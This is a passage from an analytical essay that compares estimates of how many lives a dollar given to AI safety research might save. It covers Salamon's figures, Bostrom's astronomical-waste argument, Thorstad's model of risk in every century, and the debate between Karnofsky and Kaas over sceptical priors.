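Someone familiar with the camp soon said that a couple of participants had drafted the model, and that the Institute neither taught it there nor advocated it. This person made similar calculations but expected much less from persuading 30 percent of researchers, partly because researchers are not the only people who decide how AI gets built. The Institute's circle was thus quick to separate this supporter's estimate from the organisation, whereas Vassar, a short time later, treated Salamon's estimate as the Institute's.

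### Why the estimates differ

A 2010 argument on LessWrong produced a much less favourable calculation. A sceptical reader asked to see the calculation that was supposed to persuade people to give most of their money to the Institute. Others replied that nobody could estimate the risk from AI the way astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids, whose orbits are predictable and whose past impacts are recorded in the Moon's craters. One commenter tried anyway, assuming that AI had a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction within a century and that spending $10 million a year would make people cautious enough to reduce that risk by a tenth. The commenter concluded that $1 billion would save about a million lives, at $1,000 each, which was roughly what the best conventional charities achieved.

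This arithmetic is also wrong. A tenth of 1 percent of 7 billion people is 7 million, so the cost is about $143 per life. The mistakes in both calculations made AI safety look worse than the inputs implied, so it is hard to attribute them to wishful thinking.

The table compares the estimates after correcting the arithmetic. It counts only people alive at the time. The inputs in Salamon's row are calculated from her four probabilities and her final result.

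| Estimate | Risk without the work | Share of the risk removed | Total cost | Lives per dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minicamp model | 10 percent | 30 percent | $10 million | 21 | $0.05 |
| Salamon's talk | 46 percent | 15 percent | $60 million | 8 | $0.12 |
| Minicamp model with Srinivasan's reductions | 10 percent | 0.1 percent | $10 million | 0.07 | $14 |
| 2010 comment | 1 percent | 10 percent | $1 billion | 0.007 | $143 |

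The highest cost per life saved in the table is nearly 3,000 times the lowest. Estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 46, but estimates of how much of it a given sum of money would remove differ even more. In the minicamp model, $1 million removes 3 percent of the risk. Salamon's figures imply about 0.25 percent. The figure for both Srinivasan and the 2010 commenter is 0.01 percent, 300 times less than in the minicamp model. Their final answers differ only because one assumes ten times as much risk as the other.

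This input also had the least support. Salamon had given reasons for thinking that AI would be dangerous, but nobody had evidence about what $1 million of safety research would achieve. Even the price of a paper was uncertain. The blog post *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009) shows that the Institute, then abbreviated "SIAI", had priced one at $5,960 in its 2010 campaign. That covered 1.9 months of a researcher's time at $2,400 a month, plus $1,400 for attending a conference. If the minicamp participants had used this price instead of $100,000, their estimate would have been about 350 lives per dollar. However, a quick conference paper would probably persuade fewer people than the really good papers they had in mind.

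Some readers disagreed about the risk by much more than a factor of 46. One objected that the minicamp participants had given no argument for their 10 percent, and asked why it was more plausible than 0.000001 percent. At that figure, saving a life through safety research would cost about $480,000, and the reader would rather have built wells in Africa. The rest of the table doesn't matter to anyone who starts from a risk that low. For someone who accepts even a 1 percent risk, the comparison depends on how much of the risk the money removes. If it removes 10 percent, AI safety saves a life for $143 and is about four times as cost-effective as VillageReach, but if it removes only 2 percent, VillageReach is the better choice.

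The sceptic who had asked for a calculation in 2010 was not persuaded by the one offered, and disliked being told to "assume" a 1 percent risk without a reason to believe it. The commenter replied that each reader should make up a number that reflected what they believed, because refusing to give one meant, in practice, assuming that the risk was zero. The sceptic welcomed this explanation and wondered why nobody had given it before. This approach helps people work out what their own beliefs imply but gives them no reason to adopt anyone else's, so a donor who started with a very low number would still have had no reason to give.

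Another supporter tried to get around the uncertainty by claiming a very wide margin for error. *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks* credited Yudkowsky with the argument that existential risk was the most cost-effective cause, and quantified it in a spreadsheet. The writer thought readers could draw some conclusions about priorities if they believed the numbers were wrong by less than ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion). A margin that wide is hard to reach by counting only people alive today. Even a $1 million project certain to save all 7 billion of them would be less than seven orders of magnitude more cost-effective than VillageReach.

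### The missing paper on philanthropy

In 2010 the sceptic also asked for somebody to write an introductory paper that argued from the evidence to the conclusion that the risk was serious and that donating to the Institute would reduce it. The paper should lay out the formulas and cite people outside the Institute. The Institute's 2010 campaign already included a similar project, an academic paper on AI risk philanthropy.

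Donors to that campaign could choose which project to fund. The Institute promised that any fully funded proposal would become a public commitment, and people giving at least $1,000 could contact Salamon about new topics. In February 2010, with the campaign $11,840 short of its $100,000 goal, Anissimov (2010) reminded readers of the Institute's blog that they could still earmark gifts for particular proposals, many of them for academic papers. Donors earmarked gifts for only two papers, and most of the money went into the Institute's general funds.

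In 2011, a reader of *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* asked what had become of the papers. One of the researchers involved answered that the Institute had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to finish them, and that its system for reporting progress to donors had failed. Several of the papers had appeared in some form after long delays. One on the coherence of human goals had gone to a 2010 conference on artificial general intelligence, and another on how to contain a superintelligence had been accepted for a conference that was then cancelled.

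An author outside the Institute had agreed to write the paper on philanthropy but never delivered it, and the person who took it over had not finished it either. In its summer 2011 appeal, the Institute listed among its plans "well-researched documents making the case for existential risk reduction as optimal philanthropy". At the end of the year, it was still planning to publish one such document.

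## Does the argument depend on counting future generations?

Salamon counted only the 7 billion people a catastrophe would kill. Many of the Institute's supporters also counted everyone who might ever live if humanity survives, which can add dozens of zeros to the number of lives at stake.

Her version can also count people born after 2009, because the first step on her slide was that somebody *eventually* builds AI, with no date. If that took 150 years, none of the 7 billion victims would have been born when she spoke. So she has to assume that killing 7 billion people is just as bad whenever it happens. The astronomical version depends on a more disputed assumption, that it is also a loss if people who could have lived never exist.

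### Where the astronomical numbers come from

Supporters usually cited *Astronomical Waste* (2003), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity loses for each century it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He put the number of stars in the supercluster at about 10¹³. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation might build a computer around each star that performs 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each computer could simulate 10²⁵ people at once, and all of them together could simulate 10³⁸. If each simulated person lives for about a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives.

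For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, he supposed instead that 10 billion biological humans could live around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and humanity would still lose over ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

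In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom also estimated how many lives there could be if humanity never leaves Earth. If a billion people can live here for another billion years, the total is 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. He put the total at 10⁵² lives if space settlement and simulated minds are included. Even with the smaller figure, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

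### What asteroid defence costs per life

Jason Matheny had applied this kind of reasoning to asteroids in a 2007 paper, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. He estimated the cost-effectiveness of a century-long plan to find dangerous asteroids and deflect them if necessary. According to AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, he assumed that the defences would work half the time. The Lifeboat Foundation, which had Matheny on its advisory board, reported his result as about $2.50 per year of life saved. At 70 years a life, that is $175 per life saved, about a third of VillageReach's cost.

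Matheny didn't think governments had to care about the distant future to justify this spending. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes his claim that spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year would be justified even if humanity were going to die out within a generation.

A later update shows how much counting future generations adds to the estimated value. Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021) calculates in three ways the value of the actual search for asteroids, which had cost about $600 million since the 1990s. Each calculation assumes a 1 in 20 chance that early detection would avert the damage.

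| Lives counted | Chance of impact in a century | Expected lives lost in an impact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed by a 1–10 km asteroid | 1 in 5,000 | 1.9 billion | $31,600 per life |
| Everyone who might live on Earth, for asteroids above 10 km | 1 in 1.5 million | 10¹² | $18,000 per life |
| Everyone who might live in the Solar System, for asteroids above 10 km | 1 in 1.5 million | 10²⁵ | 500 million lives per dollar |

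Counting future generations on Earth reduces the cost by less than half, because asteroids large enough to threaten extinction are 300 times rarer and Newberry gave them only a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Assuming that those generations spread through the Solar System improves the result by a factor of about ten trillion. The telescopes and asteroids are the same in both rows, so all of that improvement comes from a guess about where people will live.

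Newberry compared these results with the roughly $9 million at which governments value a life and the roughly $3,500 that the best traditional charities needed to save one. At $31,600 per life, the search was a bargain for a government but a poor choice for a donor. The donor's choice also depends on how many people will live on Earth in the future. Newberry used 10¹⁴ lives, and substituting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ would cut the cost per life from $18,000 to $180, well below what the charities needed.

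AI safety looked much cheaper than asteroid defence in Salamon's talk because she estimated a far higher chance that AI would kill everyone, not because she counted more people.

### A billion billion lives for a dollar

In 2010 a LessWrong commenter claimed that giving the Institute $1 a year would save an expected 10¹⁸ lives, about 10¹⁷ times Salamon's figure. He said he had chosen numbers far less favourable than the ones he believed, apparently including a one-in-a-billion chance of advanced AI. A critic replied that this didn't help, because he had slanted the structure of the calculation by using a discount rate of zero, treating a life created as a life saved, and ignoring the cost of settling the universe.

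Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a benefit 300 years away shrinks by a factor of about 2.3 million. Another commenter worked out that this was nowhere near enough to defeat the claim:

$$\frac{10^{18}}{1.05^{300}} \approx \frac{10^{18}}{2.3 \times 10^{6}} \approx 4 \times 10^{11}$$

That still leaves about 400 billion lives per dollar. Someone else thought a 5 percent discount rate was far too high, because it would count the next generation only a quarter as much as the present one.

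But 300 years is a very short time for settling galaxies. At a 5 percent annual discount rate, 10¹⁸ lives 850 years from now are worth less than one present life. Light takes around 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so at that discount rate the people of the Virgo Supercluster would count for practically nothing today. Bostrom wrote that his argument could accommodate some discounting, which is true if there are enormous numbers of people fairly soon. One commenter suggested that people 300 years from now might be software, which can multiply by copying. On Bostrom's figures, a single star could run 10²⁵ of them.

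When asked why a life should be worth less because it comes later, the critic answered that future people don't care about his wishes, so he needn't care about theirs. This would excuse him from caring about anyone who can't care about his wishes, including most of the infants VillageReach helps. A better reason to discount future people is that they may never exist, but another commenter pointed out that this can go directly into the calculation as a probability.

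Discounting reduces Salamon's estimate much less. If the catastrophe were 30 years away, a 5 percent discount rate would lower her estimate from eight lives per dollar to about two.

The critic's cruder complaint was that, if creating a life counts as saving one, we ought to pay women to have babies and then kill the infants so that the women could get pregnant again. Counting years of life instead of lives avoids this result, because the infants would live so briefly. It still implies that paying a couple to have another child does as much good as saving an existing child, which many people reject. But even if creating a life is worth only a thousandth of saving one, the dollar still does as much good as saving 10¹⁵ people. To avoid the conclusion, someone has to give created lives no value, or value each additional one less as the numbers grow.

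The critic's objection about the cost of settling the universe was weaker. A donor with a dollar isn't deciding whether to settle it, and the people who do decide can judge whether it is worth the cost. The donor gives up whatever else the dollar could have bought, such as 1/545 of an infant's life saved through VillageReach. That seems trivial beside 10¹⁸ lives, but if saving children also makes the world slightly more likely to survive, that effect should be multiplied by 10¹⁸ too.

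### What Karnofsky granted, and what he didn't

Karnofsky made an argument like this when he met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in January 2014. The transcript (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) begins with what they called the "N lives" hypothesis, which holds that the far future is worth some enormous number of lives, N, and that causing that future to exist is as good as saving N lives. Karnofsky suggested something like 10⁵⁰ for N. Yudkowsky objected that he didn't value creating a life as highly as saving one, though he put the difference at less than a factor of ten. Karnofsky called the hypothesis very questionable but accepted it for the sake of argument.

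Even then, Karnofsky didn't think donors should concentrate on whatever might kill everyone. He argued that humanity can reach the stars only if it keeps up a growth in wealth and technology that is very recent and nobody fully understands. A disaster that ended this growth could be about as bad as extinction, and with so much guesswork he saw little point in separating the two. Yudkowsky answered that a disaster with a 90 percent chance of cutting off the future is 90 times as bad as one with a 1 percent chance. Karnofsky agreed with the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could tell the risks apart so precisely.

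Karnofsky also thought that doing ordinary good had a better record than planning for the far future. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, a summary he worked on with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, he suggested that donations to the Against Malaria Foundation might make the world more robust to catastrophe. He admitted that the effect would be small compared with what MIRI hoped to achieve. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky worried that faster economic growth would speed up AI more than safety research, in which case ordinary good works might do harm in the long run. They were much less sure of this than of their main claims about AI.

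Karnofsky complained that people kept citing *Astronomical Waste* as proof that existential risk was the most important cause, although Bostrom never discusses whether the cause is short of money. Yudkowsky checked the paper and found nothing incorrect, but he could see why people might wish it had a caveat that charities focused explicitly on existential risk aren't necessarily the best way to reduce it.

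When they returned to the hypothesis itself, they disagreed about how large N was. Yudkowsky thought it was common sense that most of the future's value would come from other stars, just as most of your meals don't come from any one restaurant. Karnofsky rejected the comparison because with restaurants he had facts to go on. He believed smart technical people would doubt that humanity could colonise the stars, and said he would easily change his mind if they didn't.

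He also questioned whether value keeps rising in proportion to the number of people. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it, where the dirt stood for present suffering. He would very much like someone to clean off the dirt. Making the painting larger might also be good, but he suspected the benefit would level off. A happy civilisation might be only three times as valuable as one of 7 billion people, however large it was.

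Karnofsky did not apply this to a donation, but Salamon's figures can be used to do so. If the surviving future is worth three times the present 7 billion lives, her probability of 7 percent and implied cost of $60 million give about 24 lives per dollar, which is much closer to her original eight than to 10¹⁸.

Yudkowsky tried to show that Karnofsky already valued a larger future. He asked whether people in the past should have cleaned up a certain chemical if they had known that doing so would prevent heart attacks and give later generations longer lives. Karnofsky wasn't sure, and said that thought experiments this far from experience rarely changed his mind.

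Yudkowsky also had doubts about adding people. He could imagine preferring a future in which the 7 billion people alive when advanced AI arrived shared all the galaxies, if they could get more happiness from those galaxies than a larger population could. So someone can believe in an astronomically valuable future without counting future generations.

The summary suggests their dispute may really have been about AI. Karnofsky thought advanced AI, if it came, was overwhelmingly likely to be good. Yudkowsky thought disaster was more likely than not, so his argument depended little on N.

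### If every century is dangerous

The philosopher David Thorstad later challenged the astronomical version in a way that works even if future people count fully. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he asked what happens if the danger doesn't end with this century. Suppose that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is then

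$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \cdots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20 percent per century, this comes to only 4*v*. If someone removes all of this century's risk, humanity is certain to get *v* from this century and then faces the same prospects as before, so the future is worth *v* + *V*. The gain is *v*, one century's worth of value, whatever the risk is. Removing a quarter of this century's risk gains a quarter of *v*.

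The hypothetical $50 million project, which removes a quarter of a 20 percent risk, saves seven lives per dollar if only people already alive count. If a century contains about 10 billion lives, a quarter of *v* is 2.5 billion lives, or 50 per dollar. Counting every future generation therefore makes the project about seven times as good, a much smaller increase than in the astronomical version of the argument.

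In this model, believing that extinction is likely doesn't strengthen the case for preventing it, as it usually would, because a higher risk in every century also means that humanity probably won't last long after being saved.

A defender can object that later centuries might be worth far more than this one, since people could spread across many stars. But crossing the galaxy would take at least a thousand centuries. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 10⁹⁷, so even 10⁵² lives would add almost nothing to the expected value. At 1 percent per century, the chance is about 1 in 23,000, so space settlement would add a great deal.

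The more important reply is that the present may be an unusually dangerous time. If the risk falls to *s* in each later century, surviving this one is worth *v*/*s*. The results for the $50 million project, which adds five percentage points to the chance of survival, are then as follows.

| Risk in each later century | Value of surviving this century | Lives per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 5*v* | 50 |
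| 1 percent | 100*v* | 1,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000*v* | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000*v* | 10 million |

The result is astronomical only if the risk soon falls to almost nothing and stays there for millions of years. If the risk stayed at 20 percent per century for 50 centuries, then even if humanity survived this century, it would have less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of surviving the other 49.

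Existential risk may eventually fall, for some reasons. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, describes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend enough on reducing them. On that view, growing richer would eventually make humanity safer. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and perhaps from plagues, but not obviously from a hostile AI that can also travel.

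If Yudkowsky was right that building a safe AI first would be a lasting solution, AI safety deserves more credit than work on risks that return every century. But to give it that credit, a donor must believe that AI is dangerous and that research can help, and also that a safe AI would protect people from nearly every later danger, practically forever.

### Counting only the people who would die

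None of this affects a calculation that counts only the people a catastrophe would kill. Bostrom considered that case in 2003, estimating that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of 6 billion people. He placed that loss in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing the risk would then be very important but not automatically the top priority, and people would need detailed calculations to decide where they could do the most good.

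*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* later repeated the estimate with newer figures. The average person was 38 and could expect to live to about 70, so killing all 7.6 billion people would destroy 247 billion years of life, almost the same as Bostrom's total. Counting years of life rather than lives makes AI safety look somewhat worse relative to VillageReach, since an infant has roughly twice as many years ahead as the average person. This hardly affects Salamon's comparison, in which the costs per life differ by a factor of over four thousand.

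However, caring only about present people can change which AI policy looks best. Bostrom gave at least a 1 percent chance that some people now alive would live to enjoy the benefits of space settlement, perhaps for billions of years. Anyone hoping for that would want technology to advance quickly, before those people died of old age, and might accept some extra risk of extinction in return. A donor who counts all future people would always choose reducing that risk over speeding up technology.

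American government agencies value a living person's life at about $10 million when they judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Jones, a Stanford economist, multiplied this by a 1 percent risk of death and concluded that avoiding the risk was worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. He noted that Americans had given up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

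The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely, so the case also depends on how much of the risk money can remove. In his main example, Jones assumed that AI had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in about a decade, that only half of this risk was avoidable, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. In the March 2025 version of the paper, he gave no weight to future generations and concluded that the best choice was to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Adding a future generation as large as the present population raised this to 29.5 percent.

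These assumptions don't seem to support so much spending. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, and spending it would lower the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. The first dollars reduce the risk more than later ones, but even the first 1 percent of a year's GDP costs $850 per person and buys a risk reduction worth only about $350. Jones appears to have measured the spending in decades of income and the value of a life in single years of income, which understates the cost tenfold.

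This doesn't invalidate the general approach. With the same assumptions about effectiveness, that first 1 percent of GDP pays for itself once the risk from AI reaches about 2.5 percent, and Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But the result depends heavily on these inputs, and in a third of his simulations the best amount to spend was zero because the risk was very small or too hard to reduce.

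Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think the astronomical argument proves too much, since it would require a government to reduce existential risk even if people now alive had to make extreme sacrifices, and a democracy can't base its policy on that.

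AI safety has to pass a harder test for a donor than for a government, because the donor could give to a health charity instead. If only the 7 billion people then alive are counted, each $1 million has to lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 4 million for AI safety to match VillageReach. This comparison doesn't depend on any view about discounting over millions of years, the value of creating people, or how dangerous later centuries will be. It does depend on the risk being substantial and on research being able to reduce it. If 10¹⁶ future lives are counted, a reduction of about 1 in 5 trillion would be enough, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could show a donor that $1 million had achieved even that.

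## Should a sceptical prior shrink such an estimate?

Without such evidence, a donor has only the estimate to rely on. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, Karnofsky argued that a weakly supported estimate should barely change a donor's mind, however high it is. GiveWell published the post on 18 August 2011, and he also published it on LessWrong.

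Karnofsky criticised what he called "explicit expected-value" decisions, in which someone multiplies a string of rough guesses, says the result is as likely to be too low as too high, and gives to whichever charity scores best. He agreed that donors should maximise the expected good they do, but denied that such a formula measures it.

One of Karnofsky's examples came from Giving What We Can. In 2010 MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, had argued that even if the charity Deworm the World wasted the 26 percent of its budget that didn't go to treating children for worms, a year of healthy life would cost $4.60 instead of $3.40. He thought this was still an excellent price, so donors needn't ask about the rest of the budget. His allowance for waste was far too small to cover the error in the $3.40 figure itself, which GiveWell found, a few weeks after Karnofsky's post, to be wrong by a factor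 of about 100.

Karnofsky also thought that people who trusted such formulas would have no reason to check them. Salamon had used expected value to argue for more checking, but a reader of the post explained why that argument fails when one option has a far higher expected value than the rest. Suppose a donor with $1 million believes that AI safety funding saves eight lives per dollar. Spending $100,000 on an investigation gives up 800,000 expected lives. If the investigation shows that AI safety is worthless, the remaining $900,000 will save about 1,650 lives through VillageReach. By the donor's own figures, the investigation loses far more lives than it could save, unless it might also reveal a better way to work on AI.

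### Why an unbiased estimate can still be too high

Estimates that are right on average can still mislead a donor who picks the charity with the highest one, because overestimated charities are overrepresented at the top of any list. Steven Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, illustrated the problem with an imaginary charity that invents "metawidgets". Initially, there is a 49.99 percent chance that metawidgets are impossible and the return is 0, a 50 percent chance that the return is 1, and a 0.01 percent chance that it is 100. An analyst who gets the right answer half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, then reports a return of 100.

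The analyst is four times as likely to report a return of 100 when the true return is 100 as when it isn't. The report raises the probability of that return from 1 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000, and the expected return from 0.51 to 0.54. The expected return rises so little because a return of 100 was so unlikely beforehand.

Websites that rank things by customer ratings face the same difficulty. Karnofsky thought a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars should obviously rank above one with three perfect reviews. He liked the method used by the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate, which in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. The same method would give the first restaurant 4.70 stars and the second 3.97.

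The choice of ten is arbitrary, though. Karnofsky recalled that the site had once used a higher number, and that little-known beers overtook the famous ones when the site lowered it to ten. BeerAdvocate can at least calculate the average rating of its beers, but a donor considering a deworming charity doesn't know how much good the average charity does, or even whether that average should cover deworming charities, health charities or all charities.

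For charities there are no reviews to count, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out a version based on uncertainty. It starts from a prior, which is what someone believes before seeing the estimate. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the estimate $x$ has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The adjusted estimate is then

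$$\frac{\mu/\sigma^2 + x/s^2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/s^2}$$

Each number gets a weight of one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so an estimate with twice the standard deviation gets a quarter of the weight.

One of Karnofsky's graphs shows a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10 whose error also has a standard deviation of 1. The adjusted estimate is 5. Yudkowsky objected that someone with that prior should practically never see such an estimate, and that anyone who did should suspect the prior instead of settling on 5. Another reader took the graph as an illustration of how the formula works, which is probably how Karnofsky meant it. Karnofsky had more confidence in his intuitions than in the mathematics, and wrote that he couldn't usefully name a prior for real charities.

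### Eight lives per dollar after the adjustment

An invented example shows how the formula changes Salamon's figure. Charities differ by large factors, so the example measures lives saved per $1,000 on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means one life, 1 means ten and 2 means a hundred. Suppose the typical charity a donor might consider saves one life per $1,000, and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of charities save between a tenth of a life and ten lives.

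Eight lives per dollar is 8,000 per $1,000, or 3.9 on this scale. Give it an error with a standard deviation of 2, which means that it could easily be 100 times too high or too low. The adjusted estimate is

$$\frac{0/1^2 + 3.9/2^2}{1/1^2 + 1/2^2} = \frac{0.975}{1.25} = 0.78$$

Converting back, 10^0.78 is about 6. The claim of 8,000 lives per $1,000 has shrunk to a median of 6.

The expected value is higher than the median because the distribution is lopsided. If the true figure is ten times the median, that adds 54 lives, but if it is a tenth of the median, that takes away only about five. The remaining standard deviation is 0.894, and the usual formula for the mean of such a distribution gives

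$$10^{0.78} \times e^{(0.894 \times \ln 10)^2/2} \approx 6 \times 8.3 \approx 50$$

Fifty lives per $1,000 is $20 a life. That is 160 times worse than Salamon's figure but still 27 times better than VillageReach's.

Srinivasan, the sponsor who had quantified his doubts about the minicamp model, pointed out that using the median as the final estimate makes the best charities look worse than they are. Karnofsky replied that he had redone his analysis with the correct formula and the results hadn't changed much. In this example the correction changes the answer eightfold, though the adjustment for the prior remains very large.

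The result also depends on how widely charities vary.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Median lives per $1,000 | Expected lives per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 89 | 18,000 |

In the last row, the "sceptical" adjustment more than doubles the estimate. Most of that expected value comes from possibilities around 3.6 million lives saved per $1,000, a rate at which about $2 million would save everyone on Earth. Nobody believed that, so a prior this wide needs an upper limit, and that limit would then largely determine the estimate.

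The centre of the prior matters just as much. A centre of one life per $1,000 is close to what the best health charities achieved, and most charities do far less. If the typical charity needs $100,000 to save a life, the same calculation gives only 1.3 expected lives per $1,000 for AI safety. If the error in VillageReach's figure is typically a factor of two, that figure also shrinks, but only to about 1.5, so the two are about equal.

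Karnofsky got his most extreme result on a linear scale rather than a logarithmic one. He took a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate $X$ whose error is as large as $X$ itself. The adjusted value is $X/(X^2+1)$, which falls as $X$ grows beyond 1. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 8,000 about 0.0001. Someone who gave the claim of 8,000 a 99.99 percent chance of being worthless would still value it at 0.8, and would think that conservative. Karnofsky offered this adjustment as a way out of Pascal's mugging.

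A reader replied that the normal distribution was wrong for a case like asteroid defence, which will almost certainly either do nothing or save the world. Under that distribution, it would be nearly as likely to kill billions of people as to save them. Karnofsky answered that he was describing uncertainty about an action's expected value, which includes doubts about whether the programme will work. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the uncertainty should be symmetrical around zero.

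A milder version of his result still holds on the logarithmic scale, provided that bigger claims have bigger errors. The error in the example is 2, about half the estimate of 3.9. The 2010 claim that a dollar saves 10¹⁸ lives is 21 on this scale. If its error is proportionally as large, its expected value is about 21 lives per $1,000, less than half of Salamon's adjusted estimate. So a donor who adjusts in this way gains nothing by counting the people of distant galaxies, while a calculation limited to people now alive keeps a good part of its advantage.

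### Kaas's case that AI safety survives

In 2011 Kaas had converted eight lives per dollar into a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the world. He wrote his reply in 2013 and disclosed that MIRI had funded it. He accepted that high estimates need some adjustment but argued that AI safety and similar causes would still rank above other causes under any reasonable prior.

He first warned that a donor counts the same doubt twice by shrinking an estimate that the person making it had already lowered because it seemed too good to be true. Karnofsky replied that he had never recommended making both adjustments for the same reason. But donors can't easily tell how much scepticism has already gone into someone else's estimate.

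Kaas mainly argued that Karnofsky's examples assumed their conclusion. In a normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean, so nobody who starts with such a belief could ever find a charity that good. To find how strong the disbelief had to be to make a difference, Kaas supposed that an estimate is either exactly right or worth nothing. He compared Salamon's eight lives per dollar with a rival charity that saves a life for $1,000, and calculated that a donor should prefer the rival only if the chance that Salamon is right is below about 1 in 10,000. With VillageReach's $545 per life, the threshold is 1 in 4,400.

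In the invented example, the chance that the truth is at least eight lives per dollar is about 1 in 4,100, so AI safety would only just win by Kaas's test. It actually won by a factor of 27. The test gives a smaller margin because it leaves out everything between the two extremes. AI safety could be 20 times less effective than Salamon thought and still save a life for $2.50, and possibilities like that make up most of the expected value.

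Kaas then tried a prior under which extreme successes are less rare. In his model every charity saves at least ten lives per $1 million, and the share that save more than a given number is inversely proportional to that number to the power of 1.5. One charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per $1 million, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. He thought evidence could overcome even one-in-a-million odds, because nearly all of the million charities are obviously not attempting anything so ambitious. One reader gave the example of a donkey sanctuary, which donors can rule out at once. If donors can recognise the best health charities, which are one in 1,000, Kaas saw no reason why careful thought couldn't narrow the field by another factor of 1,000.

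He also pointed out that everyday evidence overcomes long prior odds all the time. If you meet a friend in a foreign country, the odds against it being that person may have been billions to one, but after a good look you are almost certain.

Salamon's figure is much more extreme than the ones Kaas tested, at about one in 700 million under his model. Combining her estimate with that model, and assuming the same error as before, gives an expected 0.1 lives per $1,000, less than a tenth of VillageReach's figure. But if a donor is already sure, before looking at the estimate, that AI safety belongs in the top one in 1,000, the result is about five lives per $1,000, which is better than VillageReach.

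Charities in that top group already save three lives per $1,000 on average, so Salamon's estimate only raises the figure for AI safety from three to five. Grouping AI safety with those charities, rather than with a group that includes donkey sanctuaries, raises the figure far more than anything on her slide.

So it matters how someone would earn a place in the top group. Kaas noted that local feel-good charities don't produce plausible calculations showing that they are extremely effective, so the existence of such a calculation is itself evidence, though it seems weak. In the comments, Yudkowsky thought both of Salamon's 80 percent figures were suspiciously moderate, as if chosen to sound reasonable. Moderate guesses guarantee a high answer. Someone who puts all four steps at 30 percent gets a product of 0.8 percent, which at Salamon's implied cost is still almost one life per dollar.

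### What Karnofsky and Kaas agreed on

Some of Kaas's arguments came from Carl Shulman, who thought Karnofsky's priors conflicted with known facts. Vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Under a normal prior, only one charity in hundreds of billions should be more than seven standard deviations above the mean. On the logarithmic scale in the invented example, a charity a few hundred times better than typical is only about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle, or one in 160, so this objection works against the normal prior but not the log-normal one.

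Shulman's "charity doomsday argument" applied to both. If humanity has a good chance of a vast future, then past work such as tracking asteroids was immensely cost-effective. The prior rules out charities that good, so anyone who holds it must conclude that humanity has no vast future, which is an odd thing to infer from a belief about charities.

Karnofsky wasn't persuaded and replied that extinction might be unlikely, or that small actions by many people might prevent it, in which case no single charity would deserve much credit. Beckstead suggested defining the prior to include an action's effects on the far future. Ordinary charities would then have enormous expected effects too, and a large future would no longer conflict with the belief that charities are fairly similar.

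Kaas had tried to measure one such effect and found it tiny. If a poor country of 100 million people makes a month's difference to when humanity starts settling space, saving one life there brings the date forward by about 25 milliseconds. Other researchers had estimated that a year's delay loses humanity about one galaxy out of 6.3 billion. On these figures, saving a life for $1,000 does as much for the long-run future as cutting the risk of extinction by roughly one part in eight billion billion. But the calculation covers only the speed of progress, and Beckstead and Karnofsky were thinking mostly of safety.

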